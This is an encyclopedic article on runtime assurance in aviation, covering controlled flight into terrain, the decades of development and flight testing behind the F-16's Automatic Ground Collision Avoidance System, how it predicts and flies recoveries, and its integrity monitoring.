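# Runtime assurance in aviation: from the F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System to ASTM F3269

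## Controlled flight into terrain and the idea of an automatic fallback

Runtime assurance (RTA) keeps a system safe by monitoring it in operation and overriding it when needed, instead of proving every part safe beforehand. On an aircraft, a pilot or an unproven program does the flying, while a simpler, better-tested monitor checks whether the aircraft is about to break a safety limit. If it is, the monitor hands control to a trusted fallback. The best-known example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) on the F-16 fighter. When the aircraft is about to hit the ground, Auto GCAS takes control, flies it away from the terrain and then returns control to the pilot. Engineers have used the same arrangement to oversee computer programs, and ASTM International has standardised it as ASTM F3269, a standard practice for aircraft systems that contain complex functions such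 as a machine-learned autopilot.

### How a working aircraft hits the ground

Auto GCAS exists to prevent controlled flight into terrain (CFIT). *Causes and Remedies of Controlled Flight into Terrain* (Moroze and Snow, 1999) describes this as an accident in which a crew unintentionally flies a flyable aircraft into the earth or a man-made obstacle. People who work on fighters use the term more broadly. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test*, by the system's developers, also counts crashes in which disorientation has weakened the pilot's control of the aircraft. The Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL), which developed Auto GCAS with Lockheed Martin, includes crashes in which the pilot has passed out, so "controlled" means little more than that nothing was wrong with the aircraft.

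In commercial aviation most of these accidents happen during descent and landing, often in cloud, but the Air Force pattern is different. Moroze and Snow cite a 1994 review of 229 Air Force cases since 1980, in which an analyst named Krause found that 78 per cent happened in daylight and 72 per cent in weather clear enough to fly by eye. Those shares largely reflect when the Air Force flies, but they still mean poor visibility cannot explain most of the crashes.

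Air & Space Forces Magazine put the F-16's CFIT toll at 87 aircraft and 69 lives between 1979 and the years just before Auto GCAS entered service. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) gives 34 accidents and 24 deaths for 1992 to 2004 alone. When the Air Force was about to field the system in September 2014, *F-16 collision-avoidance system could save lives* (Doby, 2014) reported an estimate that CFIT caused 26 per cent of F-16 losses and 75 per cent of F-16 deaths. AFRL has since repeated the 75 per cent figure but put the share of aircraft losses at roughly half; the difference may come from the years counted or from what counts as a loss. CFIT's share of deaths is much larger than its share of aircraft losses, probably because a pilot about to fly into the ground often doesn't know it, while one whose engine has failed usually does and has a chance to eject.

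A pilot can end up in that position in several ways. In a hard turn, the pilot's body bears several times the force of gravity, or several G. Blood drains from the brain, vision narrows to a tunnel, and the pilot may lose consciousness (G-induced loss of consciousness, or G-LOC). The aircraft then keeps flying with nobody in control, and a steep turn can quickly become a dive.

Spatial disorientation is a failure to perceive correctly the aircraft's attitude, position or motion, and it affects pilots who are fully awake. The balance organs of the inner ear evolved for life on the ground, and without a visible horizon or instruments the brain cannot fully distinguish gravity from acceleration. A pilot who speeds up in cloud may feel the nose rising and push it down. *Human limits in next-generation fighter aviation* estimates that disorientation accounts for 20 to 38 per cent of fatal military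 accidents worldwide. The range is wide partly because investigators often have to use the weather and the manoeuvre to infer what a dead pilot perceived, which *Orientation and disorientation in aviation* identifies as a weakness. Training has not solved the problem, and *Findings from interviews with pilots on spatial disorientation* reports no downward trend in such accidents over four decades. Disorientation killed two F-16 pilots in the last two months of 2014, one during an intercept over the Gulf of Mexico and the other on a landing approach in the Middle East.

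Other pilots stop paying attention to their height above the ground. AFRL lists target fixation, distraction and task saturation (more work than the pilot can keep up with) as causes. In a strafing attack, the pilot deliberately points the aircraft at the ground, and aiming for a second or two too long can leave no margin for pulling up. Moroze and Snow found that accident reports listed a lapse in situation awareness (the pilot's grasp of where the aircraft is and where it is going) in more than half of the Air Force's CFIT cases.

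Colonel Pete Mapes, a pilot and physician, reviewed the accident record for the Air Force in 2003. Shapiro's *Point of Recovery* reports that Mapes concluded most deaths in fighter and attack aircraft occurred because pilots reacted too slowly or could not react at all, not because of combat or mechanical failure.

### Why warnings were not enough

Before Auto GCAS, the Air Force tried to prevent these accidents by warning the pilot, and engineers put six different warning systems on the F-16. Amy Burns, who managed AFRL's collision avoidance programme, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the accident rate per flight hour had not changed despite these systems.

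Warnings cannot help an unconscious pilot. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes a flight over Arizona in May 2016 in which a student F-16 pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 G. The aircraft fell from above 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic voice called out the altitude and then an order to pull up, and the instructor, flying nearby, radioed three times with growing alarm. The student survived because the aircraft had Auto GCAS. A disoriented pilot can hear a warning but may respond by moving the stick in exactly the wrong way.

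Timing is the other difficulty. A warning has to come early enough for the pilot to hear it, believe it, decide and act. Fighter pilots spend much of their time deliberately diving at the ground or flying low over it, so an early warning often sounds when nothing is wrong. According to Burns, pilots came to ignore such warnings or switched them off. Later warnings would annoy pilots less but would also prevent fewer deaths.

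Airliners have the same trade-off in a milder form. In the mid-1970s the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) required them to carry a ground proximity warning system. Moroze and Snow report that CFIT accidents fell from about nine a year to about four, so warnings can work for crews who are conscious and have some time. But because of false alarms, crews learned to pause and check whether the danger was real. Flight recorders from two airlines showed that pilots took 5.4 seconds on average to react, long enough to fall nearly 5,000 feet at the Arizona student's rate of descent, and some took 13 seconds. A typical warning came only about 15 seconds before impact.

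Krause also went through the 229 accidents one at a time to estimate how much an automatic recovery would add. He judged that a ground collision warning would probably have prevented 129 (56 per cent) and an automatic recovery 165 (72 per cent). Adding the cases marked "possibly prevented" narrows the gap to 150 against 168. These are one analyst's judgements about what might have happened, so the exact difference should not carry much weight. It makes sense, though, that automatic recovery would prevent more accidents, because automation helps most where the pilot cannot respond. Krause also thought that 53 of the accidents would probably have happened even with automatic recovery.

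Software needs a way to move the control surfaces before it can take over from the pilot. In a fly-by-wire aircraft, the stick has no mechanical link to those surfaces. It sends electrical signals to a flight control computer, which calculates how far each surface should move and commands the actuators. A program in a digital flight control computer can therefore replace the pilot's command with its own, without new machinery to pull on the stick. AFRL concentrated on such aircraft for this reason. The older F-16s were a problem because their flight control computers were analogue, and so, as Burns put it, "there was no software to modify".

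### Proving software safe beforehand

A program that can override a pilot needs to be right. Civil aviation normally seeks that confidence through design assurance, which is evidence gathered during development that hardware or software meets its requirements. The FAA calls this development assurance. *System Design and Analysis* (2024), an FAA advisory circular for large passenger and cargo aircraft, uses the term for all the planned work that gives adequate confidence that developers have found and corrected errors in requirements, design and implementation.

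The main document for software is DO-178C, which the American body RTCA and its European counterpart EUROCAE produced together. Under the FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017), following DO-178C is one acceptable way to meet the rules. The amount of work depends on the software's assurance level, from A to E, which reflects how bad a failure could be. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, normally meaning several deaths and the loss of the aircraft. It has 71 objectives, while Level D, where the consequences would be minor, has 26. Level E software has no effect on safety and has no objectives. Much of the required work is tracing each requirement to the lines of code that carry it out and the tests that check them, and tracing each line of code back to a requirement.

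The standard for the worst failures is severe. A catastrophic failure condition must be "extremely improbable", which the FAA defines as not expected to occur in the whole operating life of all aircraft of a type. In numbers, that is about one in a billion per flight hour, or less. British regulators arrived at the figure through their work on Concorde. They took the rate of severe accidents to be about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems caused a tenth of them. They then assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic system failures to worry about and shared the allowance equally among them:

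10⁻⁶ × 1/10 × 1/100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

No test programme can demonstrate a rate like that directly. A thousand aircraft, each flying 3,000 hours a year, would need more than three centuries to log a billion hours. Engineers rely instead on redundancy, analysis and disciplined development. The FAA does not accept a calculated probability alone. It also requires that no single failure lead to catastrophe, and if experience indicates that a failure can occur, a low calculated probability is not enough to dismiss it. Software is even harder to assess this way, because it fails when circumstances expose an existing mistake rather than by wearing out. Nobody can look up a failure rate for such mistakes, so the assurance level has to serve in its place.

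All this assumes that somebody designed the software and can explain it. A neural network's behaviour comes from numerical weights that a training process adjusts using example data, not from instructions written by a programmer. According to the FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, which sets out the agency's thinking as of 2024, training breaks the chain that links software to its requirements and tests. In a conventional autopilot, an engineer can point to the code that limits the angle of bank, the requirement behind it and the test that checks it. A trained network may have thousands of weights, none of which corresponds to a bank limit. Engineers can test the network's outputs, but they cannot derive its weights from requirements, and they may be unable to list the ways it could go wrong. The difficulty grows if the network continues to learn in service, because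 the version in the air is no longer the one that engineers tested.

### A primary controller, a monitor, a switch and a fallback

Runtime assurance leaves the primary controller, whether a person or a program, free to fly the aircraft as long as the flight stays safe. A monitor checks the aircraft's state and, in some designs, the primary controller's commands. If the aircraft is in danger of crossing a safety limit, a switch transfers control to a fallback, whose only job is to get the aircraft to safety or keep it there. The monitor has to act before the limit is reached, while recovery is still possible.

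An automatic fallback is attractive because engineers need not understand everything the primary controller might do. A monitor for ground collision needs data on the aircraft, the terrain and the available recovery, but not on the cause of the dive. The pilot may be unconscious or staring at a target, or an autopilot may have a bug. Hobbs and colleagues argue that checking the safety mechanism therefore gets no harder as the primary controller grows more complex, and that engineers do not have to repeat the work whenever that controller changes. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* (2023) presents RTA as the most likely near-term route to certifying advanced controllers, until engineers can prove the properties of neural networks directly. Auto GCAS itself contains no machine learning.

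RTA still requires design assurance, but it moves most of the burden onto the monitor, the switch and the fallback, which must be trustworthy enough for the danger involved. It is unclear how much this reduces the work. *Run Time Assurance as an Alternate Concept to Contemporary Development Assurance Processes* (Peterson, DeVore and colleagues, 2020), a study for NASA, compared development with and without RTA for the flight control system of a hypothetical electric air taxi. The conventional approach needed 880 software assurance activities and the RTA approach 848, under 4 per cent fewer. Both needed the same 110 activities at the aircraft and system level. The counts depend on the details of the development plan. Peterson and colleagues expected the main benefit to come later, when developers could revise the advanced software without changing the trusted parts.

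Hobbs and colleagues also caution that RTA is meant to add confidence and does not justify using a primary controller that nobody trusts. An autopilot that triggers the fallback every few minutes is not much use, and each takeover brings its own risks. The argument for RTA also fails if the monitor uses a poor model of the aircraft, because a recovery that works in the model may fail in flight.

The automatic fallback in aviation has two origins. The first is the F-16, for which engineers spent decades building an automatic recovery that pilots would tolerate. The second is software engineering, where methods for containing programs that nobody could fully verify led to ASTM F3269, whose first worked example is ground collision avoidance.

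## Two decades of flight tests on the F-16, from the 1980s to 2010

Work on the F-16's automatic recovery began in 1984 on the AFTI/F-16, a modified F-16. The Air Force and NASA used this aircraft in the Advanced Fighter Technology Integration (AFTI) programme to test digital flight controls, voice commands and other new equipment. AFRL managed the collision avoidance work and developed the system with Lockheed Martin. The test team flew from NASA's Dryden Flight Research Center at Edwards Air Force Base in California.

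In *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014) reconstructed the programme's history from documents and the engineers' accounts. They found that for more than a decade, until 1997, the programme treated the system as a safety aid for other tests, not as research in its own right. The first version covered only part of the aircraft's range of speeds and attitudes and relied on a radar altimeter, which measures the distance to the ground below and cannot detect a mountain ahead. Between 1990 and 1992, engineers added a digital terrain map so that the computer could compare the aircraft's predicted path with the ground in front of it.

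In 1995 the system prevented the loss of the AFTI/F-16. *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP* (Skoog, 2009) lists that save, 22 years of development, more than 2,500 automatic recoveries in flight and more than 40 evaluation pilots. The totals include work on avoiding other aircraft as well as the ground. Mark Skoog directed the F-16 tests for the Air Force in the 1990s and later managed the project for NASA.

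The Air Force's money for the work ran out in 1996, and the team looked for a foreign partner. Sweden had good reason to be interested because its air force routinely flew 100 feet above mountainous terrain and had a CFIT rate about twice the American one. The Swedish defence procurement agency (FMV) and Saab, which builds the Gripen fighter, joined the project, and Sweden shared the cost. *Results of a Joint US/Swedish Auto Ground Collision Avoidance System Program* (Swihart, Barfield and colleagues, 1998) lists the Gripen and the F-16 as the two aircraft that might receive the system.

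### How late a takeover has to be

The partners' first flights, in 1997, dealt with nuisance activations, in which the system works as designed but takes over when nobody needs it to. Pilots flew at the ground in different conditions and pulled up by hand when they reached the limit of their comfort. They then rated their anxiety, which helped engineers spot the runs on which a pilot had pulled up earlier or later than intended. Pilots typically began the pull-up about 1.5 seconds before it would have been too late, and Niedober and colleagues report that this figure was a fair approximation across conditions.

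Earlier attempts to define a nuisance had used height above the ground. The new measure was available reaction time, the number of seconds a recovery could be delayed and still avoid the ground. This is shorter than the time to impact because a recovery uses up height, so a diving F-16 can have no available reaction time left while it is still seconds from the ground.

Height is a poor measure because the time it leaves the pilot depends on how the aircraft is flying. An F-16 descending at 900 feet per second loses 1,350 feet in 1.5 seconds. At 465 knots in a shallow 5-degree dive, it loses about 100 feet in the same time. A fixed height that protects the pilot in the faster descent would therefore cause constant takeovers in low-level flight. Available reaction time also accounts for the aircraft's performance, since a heavily loaded fighter needs more room to pull up and so must start sooner.

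The 1.5-second figure also explains why better warnings could not have solved the problem. Niedober and colleagues cite earlier work showing that even an alert pilot needs at least two seconds to begin a proper recovery consistently. A warning early enough to leave those two seconds would come sooner than pilots want. An automatic recovery can wait longer because it needs no allowance for human reaction time. Amy Burns of AFRL told Air & Space Forces Magazine that her team designed the F-16 system to act with between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds left. *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, by Koltai, Ho and colleagues, puts the takeover at 1.5 seconds. The two accounts are consistent if 1.5 seconds is the earliest acceptable moment and the system normally waits longer.

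### Three rules in order of priority

The developers worked to three rules, and preventing collisions was the last of them. Skoog sets them out as follows:

1. Do no harm. The system should move the aircraft only if there is reasonable certainty that doing so will not make things worse.
2. Do not impede the pilot. A pilot must be able to fly the mission without nuisance activations.
3. Prevent collisions.

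The design rules for Auto GCAS rank preventing crashes third. In *Automatic Aircraft Collision Avoidance Algorithm Design for Fighter Aircraft*, Turner, Lehmann and colleagues (2012) explain this ranking for a sister system that prevents collisions between aircraft and follows the same rules. They argue that partial protection that pilots accept is better than complete protection that they reject. A system that could prevent 90 per cent of crashes and stayed on would prevent far more than one that could prevent them all but was off half the time. F-16 pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, and the Air Force had already seen pilots ignore or switch off ground warnings. Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015) interviewed 15 test pilots for *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System* and found that the pilots trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms.

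The first rule has a different justification because it concerns accidents that the system causes, rather than those it fails to prevent. For example, bad data could make the system roll a healthy aircraft into a hill. Skoog's design therefore checks its own data and equipment before commanding a recovery.

Both rules reduce protection. When the checks suggest that the data may be wrong, the system does not act, and if the data was in fact right, the pilot may die in a crash that a recovery would have prevented. Because the system waits until the last moment, errors in the map, the aircraft's measured position and the predicted recovery must all fit within the 1.5 seconds. If they don't, engineers following the order of the rules must give up some protection before they accept more nuisance activations. The version flown in 1998 also gave no protection on final approach, because lowering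 the landing gear put the system on standby.

### The 1998 campaign

In 1998 the team tested a system that covered the whole range of flight conditions. *Testing of an Automatic, Low Altitude, All Terrain Ground Collision Avoidance System* (Fergione, Weigelt and colleagues, 1998) describes the move from the research aircraft to a two-seat F-16D much closer to the production model. In 29 flights that autumn, the team made more than 350 test manoeuvres, many of them dives at the ground or at mountainsides. *NASA Pioneers Ground Collision Avoidance System* gives a combined total of 556 manoeuvres in 49 flights for 1997 and 1998. The team wanted to know whether the system could prevent the common kinds of fatal accident, and whether it would interfere with ordinary tactical flying.

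*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, an Aviation Week reporter's account of a demonstration flight with the project pilot, Kevin Prosser, shows how the team approached both questions. The crew could set a minimum altitude that the system would treat as the ground. To simulate a G-LOC accident, Prosser set this floor at 6,000 feet, began a hard turn above 20,000 feet and then relaxed his grip. The nose dropped until the aircraft was diving at 55 degrees and 530 knots. The system took over at about 12,200 feet and stopped the descent 280 feet above the artificial floor, still more than a mile above the real ground.

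To look for nuisance activations, Prosser lowered the floor to 50 feet and flew a tactical route about 200 feet up at 520 to 560 knots. He crossed power lines and ridges, sometimes rolling upside down to pull the aircraft down the far side. The system never intervened. The test pilots were less willing to trust it on the steepest runs at a mountain, and none of them would set the floor below 100 feet for a 30-degree dive at the slope.

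The flights also led the team to limit the pilot's control during a recovery. Pilots had insisted on the final say, so the early design let them override the recovery at any time. Skoog told the reporter that overriding it in the wrong direction for just 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of altitude. The team then locked out the pilot's roll and yaw commands during a recovery but let the pilot pull up harder. The pilot could still cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick or by pushing the stick firmly forward.

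Skoog later said that the 1998 evaluation showed the system could have prevented 98 per cent of the F-16's past accidents (Cragg, 2009, *Software proves effective in avoiding aircraft crashes*). He presumably meant ground collisions, since automatic recovery cannot fix an engine failure. The figure is well above Krause's 72 per cent, but Krause was judging the idea of automatic recovery across the Air Force's whole fleet, whereas Skoog's team was testing a particular system on the aircraft it was built for. The 98 per cent figure measures how the system performed on known accidents under test conditions, not how many deaths it would prevent in service.

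### From a working system to a funded one

The reporter judged the system about 95 per cent ready for production, but the Air Force did not start fitting it to its fighters until 2014. Aviation Week's *Stark Terror, Close Calls Highlight Navigation System Evaluations* (2019) attributes the delay to budget constraints and leadership decisions.

Test pilots who had flown the system told Koltai and colleagues more about the resistance to it. Safety equipment tended to have lower funding priority than combat equipment. Some people in the Air Force believed that CFIT "weeds out the weak", so a system to prevent it looked like help for pilots who shouldn't be flying fighters. The interviewees also thought older pilots, who by then held many of the decision-making posts, would be among the slowest to trust automation.

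Skoog remembers pilots as easier to convince than flight control specialists. He told Plane & Pilot's *Future Flight* that pilots saw the logic once he explained how late the system would act, because a pilot with a split second left had obviously misunderstood the situation and was better off not flying the aircraft. The specialists were more alarmed and pointed out that nobody had done this before. These accounts come from people close to the programme, so the opponents' reasons may have been better than they sound here. A flight control engineer had good grounds to worry about software that could roll a fighter faster than its pilot could.

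The team kept demonstrating the system, including flights in 2000 and 2001 for a Pentagon test office and for Air Combat Command, the part of the Air Force that runs its fighter force. The bigger change came in May 2003, when the Secretary of Defense ordered the armed services to halve their accidents. Pete Mapes reviewed the accident record that year and then wrote a business case for automatic collision avoidance in fighters and attack aircraft, concluding that fighters could meet the accident target only with Auto GCAS. Supporters also began to present the system as improving combat capability as well as safety, which helped with officials who gave safety equipment a low priority.

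According to Whitcomb and colleagues, who developed the system, a working group under the Pentagon's Defense Safety Oversight Council recommended Auto GCAS as the way to meet a separate goal of cutting CFIT accidents by 75 per cent. In 2006 and 2007 the council provided $2.5 million to start a new programme. The Pentagon forecast that collision avoidance would save around 250 lives and 280 fighters worth $12.7 billion over 25 years. In Skoog's breakdown, ground collision avoidance in the Air Force accounts for 62 of those lives and 81 of the aircraft. These projections supported a funding request, but even a small fraction of the benefit would have covered the initial investment many times over.

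The 1998 flights had already supplied most of the technical evidence, so the order to reduce accidents probably ended the deadlock. By 2009, Skoog had counted seven accidents and five deaths since the new project began that the system could have prevented had it been in service.

### The 2009–2010 campaign

The new programme was meant to turn a research system into one the Air Force could put on its production aircraft. According to NASA's *Automatic Collision Avoidance Technology* (2010), the Pentagon paid for the work through AFRL, while NASA led the test team, maintained the F-16D and supplied the chief pilot. Flights ran from autumn 2009 to August 2010.

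Skoog's plan covered speeds from 200 knots to the aircraft's maximum, dives of up to 90 degrees, and every attitude from upright to inverted. It also varied the weapons and fuel tanks under the wings, because their weight and drag affect the pull-up. Crews flew collision runs over smooth ground and mountains. Separate nuisance tests included structured and unstructured flying, followed by an operational assessment. The team also wanted to measure how much of the system's total error came from navigation, the terrain map and the autopilot, and to check that the recovery stayed within a pilot's physical limits.

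A test like this is hard to run safely because the system acts only at the last moment, and the crew cannot tell until then whether it has failed. The team simulated every run before flying it. Over smooth terrain, the first flights of a given run left at least four seconds of available reaction time. Later flights cut this to three, then two, and finally 1.5 seconds, the minimum the plan allowed for these simulated accidents. The team stopped the sequence earlier if the crew reached the limit of their comfort.

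On a typical mountain run, the crew first confirmed the settings with a control room on the ground. They pointed the aircraft at the peak, checked that the system was active and waited while the controllers counted down. The controllers watched altitude, dive angle, bank angle, airspeed and the state of the system, and called an abort if any of these went outside its limits. The pilot then squeezed the gun trigger, which on this aircraft commanded an immediate recovery, and finished the pull-up by hand. Tight limits had already proved useful on the 1998 demonstration flight, when the control room stopped a simulated bombing accident after the dive, planned at about 20 degrees, steepened to 28.

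A minimum of 1.5 seconds protected the crews, but it was longer than the 0.25 to 0.8 seconds Burns gives for the finished system. Confidence in that last second had to come partly from simulation, so Skoog made validating the simulator one of the aims of the flights and planned extra tests in conditions where the simulator was known to perform poorly.

Wright-Patterson Air Force Base's *AFRL concludes Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance flight testing* (2010) reports a final total of 103 flights, more than 141 flight hours and more than 1,600 automatic recoveries, or about 15 a flight. The last flight crossed Death Valley and the Sierra Nevada, combining simulated accidents with low flying to check for nuisance activations. Charles Canney, a Lockheed engineer who had worked on the design since 1989, was aboard with NASA's pilot. He said the system did not activate even when they flew low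 enough for him to see dirt coming up off the desert floor.

The recoveries are strong evidence that the system could fly the manoeuvre across a wide range of conditions. The evidence on nuisance activations is weaker, because 141 hours is a short time for a fighter fleet. Even if crews had seen none, the true rate could have been as high as about one every 50 hours, and only service use would show what it was. In 2010 the F-16D passed to the Air Force's 416th Flight Test Squadron for production testing, with the aim of fitting the system to operational F-16s in 2014.

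## How the F-16 system decides to take control and recovers the aircraft

A computer on the F-16 predicts, twelve times a second, the path the aircraft would take if an automatic recovery began at that moment, and checks whether that path would hit the ground. *Optimal Recovery Trajectories for Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance Systems (Auto GCAS)* (Suplisson, 2015) gives this rate for the version the Air Force fielded in 2014. At 250 metres per second (about 490 knots), the aircraft travels about 21 metres between checks.

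The computer tests whether a recovery started now would clear the terrain, and the pilot keeps control as long as it would. It doesn't test the aircraft's present course because a pilot diving at a target is on course to hit the ground for most of the attack, so that test would trigger constantly.

### From position to prediction

Each cycle starts with the aircraft's position and velocity, which come from a unit that combines GPS with inertial navigation. Inertial navigation tracks the aircraft's motion using gyroscopes and accelerometers. Suplisson explains that the designers chose main sensors that transmit nothing, because transmissions would help an enemy find the aircraft. They therefore did not use a forward-looking radar as a main sensor, although it could measure the terrain directly.

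The computer must also account for how well the aircraft can climb. Skoog lists the aircraft's mass, configuration and available thrust among the inputs to the prediction. The 1998 test version tracked the fuel burned and the weight and drag of the weapons still on board.

The computer uses a digital terrain map that the pilot loads before take-off. The map is a grid of points about 90 metres apart, each with a latitude, longitude and height. Most of the heights come from a radar survey that the space shuttle Endeavour made in February 2000. The US military already had digital maps, but they combined surveys from different decades. Suplisson reports that they had breaks where map sections met and height errors of hundreds of feet, sometimes more than a thousand. Such errors are too large for a system that acts so late.

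The software first selects part of the terrain map to check the recovery path against, because checking every point for miles around would be slow. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System Design for Pre-Block 40 F-16 Configurations* (Griffin, Turner and colleagues, 2012) describes how the scanned area changes with the manoeuvre. In straight flight, it is a symmetrical fan that starts just in front of the aircraft and widens with distance. In a turn, the fan is skewed in the direction of the turn. In a steep dive, the software scans an octagon instead, because the aircraft might pull out in any direction.

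The software then divides this area into strips across the flight path, called range bins, and keeps only the highest point in each. This leaves a two-dimensional profile of the terrain ahead, with height plotted against distance.

Keeping the highest point is cautious, because the aircraft may pass to one side of it. The profile also leaves out whether ground is to the left or right. In a canyon, if a bin contains part of the wall, the profile shows ground at that height directly ahead, even when the pilot has a clear route along the canyon floor. In early flight tests, this stopped pilots from flying as low as they wanted. Engineers added a check that detects deliberate low flying and narrows the scan to its smallest size. The narrower scan causes fewer nuisance activations but gives less protection, because the profile no longer includes high ground just outside it.

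Next the computer predicts the recovery. Skoog divides the predicted path into three phases:

1. **Delay.** The aircraft carries on with its present motion for the short time before the controls respond.
2. **Manoeuvre.** The autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g.
3. **Climb-out.** The aircraft trades speed for height in a steep climb, then settles into a climb it can sustain.

The third phase matters in mountains, where levelling off may not be enough. The 1998 version of the software simulated the roll in detail and the pull-up more simply. It then calculated how much height the aircraft could gain before it slowed to a chosen climbing speed.

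Neither the predicted path nor the terrain profile is exact, so Skoog's design attaches an uncertainty to each. Suplisson describes the result as a safety buffer on top of the terrain. If any part of the recovery path touches the buffered profile, the software requests a recovery, which the engineers call a fly-up.

### From request to recovery

A separate program, the flight control coupler, flies the recovery. It runs in the flight control computer, which has redundant channels so that one failure does not disable it. Griffin and colleagues say the coupler must meet the certification standards for flight-critical software because it can command the aircraft directly. The scanning and prediction software can run on ordinary avionics without redundant channels.

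Lopez reported for FlightGlobal that in the 1998 tests, the scanning software ran in the unit that reads the pilot's mission cartridge, and the cartridge held the terrain data and the model of the aircraft. Only the coupler was in the flight control computer, which limited the amount of software that engineers had to certify to the highest standard. However, a less trustworthy part of the aircraft could then request a violent manoeuvre, so the flight controls had to check each request before acting on it.

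To recover the aircraft, the autopilot rolls and pulls up at the same time if the bank angle is 90 degrees or less. Beyond 90 degrees, pulling up would bring the nose further towards the ground, so the autopilot rolls first and starts the pull as the aircraft passes 90 degrees.

*Ground Collision Avoidance System*, the reporter's account of the 1998 demonstration flight, says the autopilot rolled the aircraft at 180 degrees a second and increased the pull by about 4 g per second. When the aircraft was upside down with its nose low, the autopilot first pushed briefly at minus 1 g to raise the nose. During one such recovery, the push threw a data cartridge, slightly larger than a video cassette, through the cover of its case and into the canopy.

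The autopilot holds the pull until the flight path clears the terrain, then returns control to the pilot. The 1998 version announced the handover with the words "You got it!" The system keeps checking afterwards, so a second hill behind the first can trigger another recovery. This happened on the demonstration flight, when another peak came into the scan about a second after the first fly-up.

Older F-16s needed extra hardware because their flight control computers were analogue. Griffin and colleagues estimated in 2012 that there were about 1,400 such aircraft, 400 of them in the US Air Force. Replacing the computers would have cost too much, and changing their circuits would have meant retesting the basic flight controls. The engineers instead put a digital processor into a spare slot in each of the computer's four redundant branches. The coupler's commands join the stick and pedal signals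 before reaching the analogue circuits, which respond as they would to a pilot. According to Suplisson, this arrangement made its first demonstration flights in 2014.

### How much height a recovery uses

A simple model shows why the timing is so tight. Suppose an aircraft flies at a constant speed V in a dive at angle γ below the horizon, with its wings already level. The pilot or autopilot pulls up with load factor n, which is the lift divided by the aircraft's weight. Part of that lift only balances gravity. The rest bends the flight path upwards, at a rate of g(n − cos γ)/V, while the aircraft loses height at V sin γ. Adding up the loss until the aircraft is level gives:

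height lost = (V²/g) · ln[(n − cos γ)/(n − 1)]

At 250 metres per second in a 45-degree dive, V²/g is about 6,370 metres. With a 5-g pull, the logarithm is ln(4.293/4), or about 0.071, so the aircraft loses about 450 metres (1,480 feet). The pull takes just under five seconds.

The aircraft is descending at 177 metres per second, so each second of delay before the pull adds 177 metres to the height needed for recovery. With one second of delay and, say, a 50-metre buffer over flat ground, the recovery has to begin at about 677 metres, which is 3.8 seconds before the aircraft would hit the ground if nobody acted. An alert pilot needs two seconds to respond to a warning, which is more than half of that time.

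At 400 metres in the same dive, a 5-g pull can no longer save the aircraft. Hobbs and colleagues compare such cases to a car travelling at 100 miles per hour two feet from a wall, which has not hit anything yet but cannot brake in time. Auto GCAS detects when the aircraft is nearing that point by repeatedly simulating one known escape manoeuvre, so it does not need to map every recoverable situation beforehand.

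Speed has a large effect because it is squared in the formula. Halving it to 125 metres per second would cut the loss to about 113 metres if the aircraft could still pull 5 g, but a slow aircraft may not have enough lift to do so. With only 2 g available, the loss at 125 metres per second is about 410 metres, nearly as much as in the original example at twice the speed.

A harder pull would also help, since at 9 g the aircraft in the example would lose only about 230 metres of altitude. Suplisson explains that the F-16's recovery reflects what the pilot's body can take, which is not necessarily the airframe's limit.

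The formula leaves out several factors that the onboard prediction has to include. The load takes about a second to build up to 5 g at 4 g per second, which adds roughly 95 metres to the altitude loss in this example. An aircraft that starts upside down needs about half a second more to roll to 90 degrees before the pull can begin. The dive also accelerates the aircraft, while the drag of a hard pull slows it. If the speed were 10 per cent higher throughout, the loss would rise by 21 per cent. In a study of recoveries for larger aircraft, Suplisson similarly assumes that speed is constant, because a recovery lasts less than ten seconds, and that the controls respond at once.

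The figure of 177 metres per second also assumes that the dive gets no steeper during the delay, but it was getting steeper in the 1995 incident in which the system saved the AFTI/F-16. Suplisson describes how a fault made an automated bombing program start a 5-g barrel roll towards the ground from 500 feet. Auto GCAS took over at about 420 feet, when the aircraft was banked at 115 degrees and in a 13-degree dive at roughly 460 knots. It stopped the descent at 290 feet.

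The pilot reacted half a second after the system did. Engineers later calculated that waiting for the pilot would have lost another 475 feet and taken the aircraft 185 feet below ground level. A steady 13-degree dive at that speed loses less than 90 feet in half a second, so most of the extra loss must have come from the bombing program, which was still rolling the aircraft upside down and pulling it towards the ground.

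### When the system stands down

According to Shapiro, harm under the "do no harm" rule includes losing control of the aircraft and exceeding the limits of the aircraft or pilot. A recovery based on false data could cause both kinds of harm.

Integrity management protects against this. In Skoog's design, the avionics check the data before requesting a recovery, and the flight controls run their own check before carrying it out. The checks inside the flight control system, which Griffin and colleagues call the System Wide Integrity Monitors, track the health of the parts that have no backup and determine whether a recovery would be safe. They run in the redundant flight control computer, so the check on a faulty data unit does not depend on that unit.

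Some errors can be found only by comparing independent sources. The 1998 version used its radar altimeter to measure the shape of the ground along the flight path and compared that with the stored map. A mismatch could mean that the map was wrong or that the aircraft was not where the navigation system placed it. The check did not work when the aircraft was upside down, because the radar altimeter could not detect the ground. The software then relied on altitude from the inertial system.

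When the combined GPS and inertial data on the production F-16 become worse than a set tolerance, the monitors put Auto GCAS on standby.

The crash of an F-16C in South Korea on 6 May 2023 shows the downside of this policy. The *United States Air Force Aircraft Accident Investigation Board Report* describes a partial loss of electrical power about 11 seconds after take-off, as the pilot was entering thick cloud. The failure corrupted the navigation data and disabled Auto GCAS. The main attitude display, which shows the pilot where the horizon is, kept moving but gave false readings without any failure warning. The standby display disagreed with it, and the pilot became disoriented. The aircraft came out of the cloud too low to recover, and the pilot ejected 710 feet above the ground with minor injuries.

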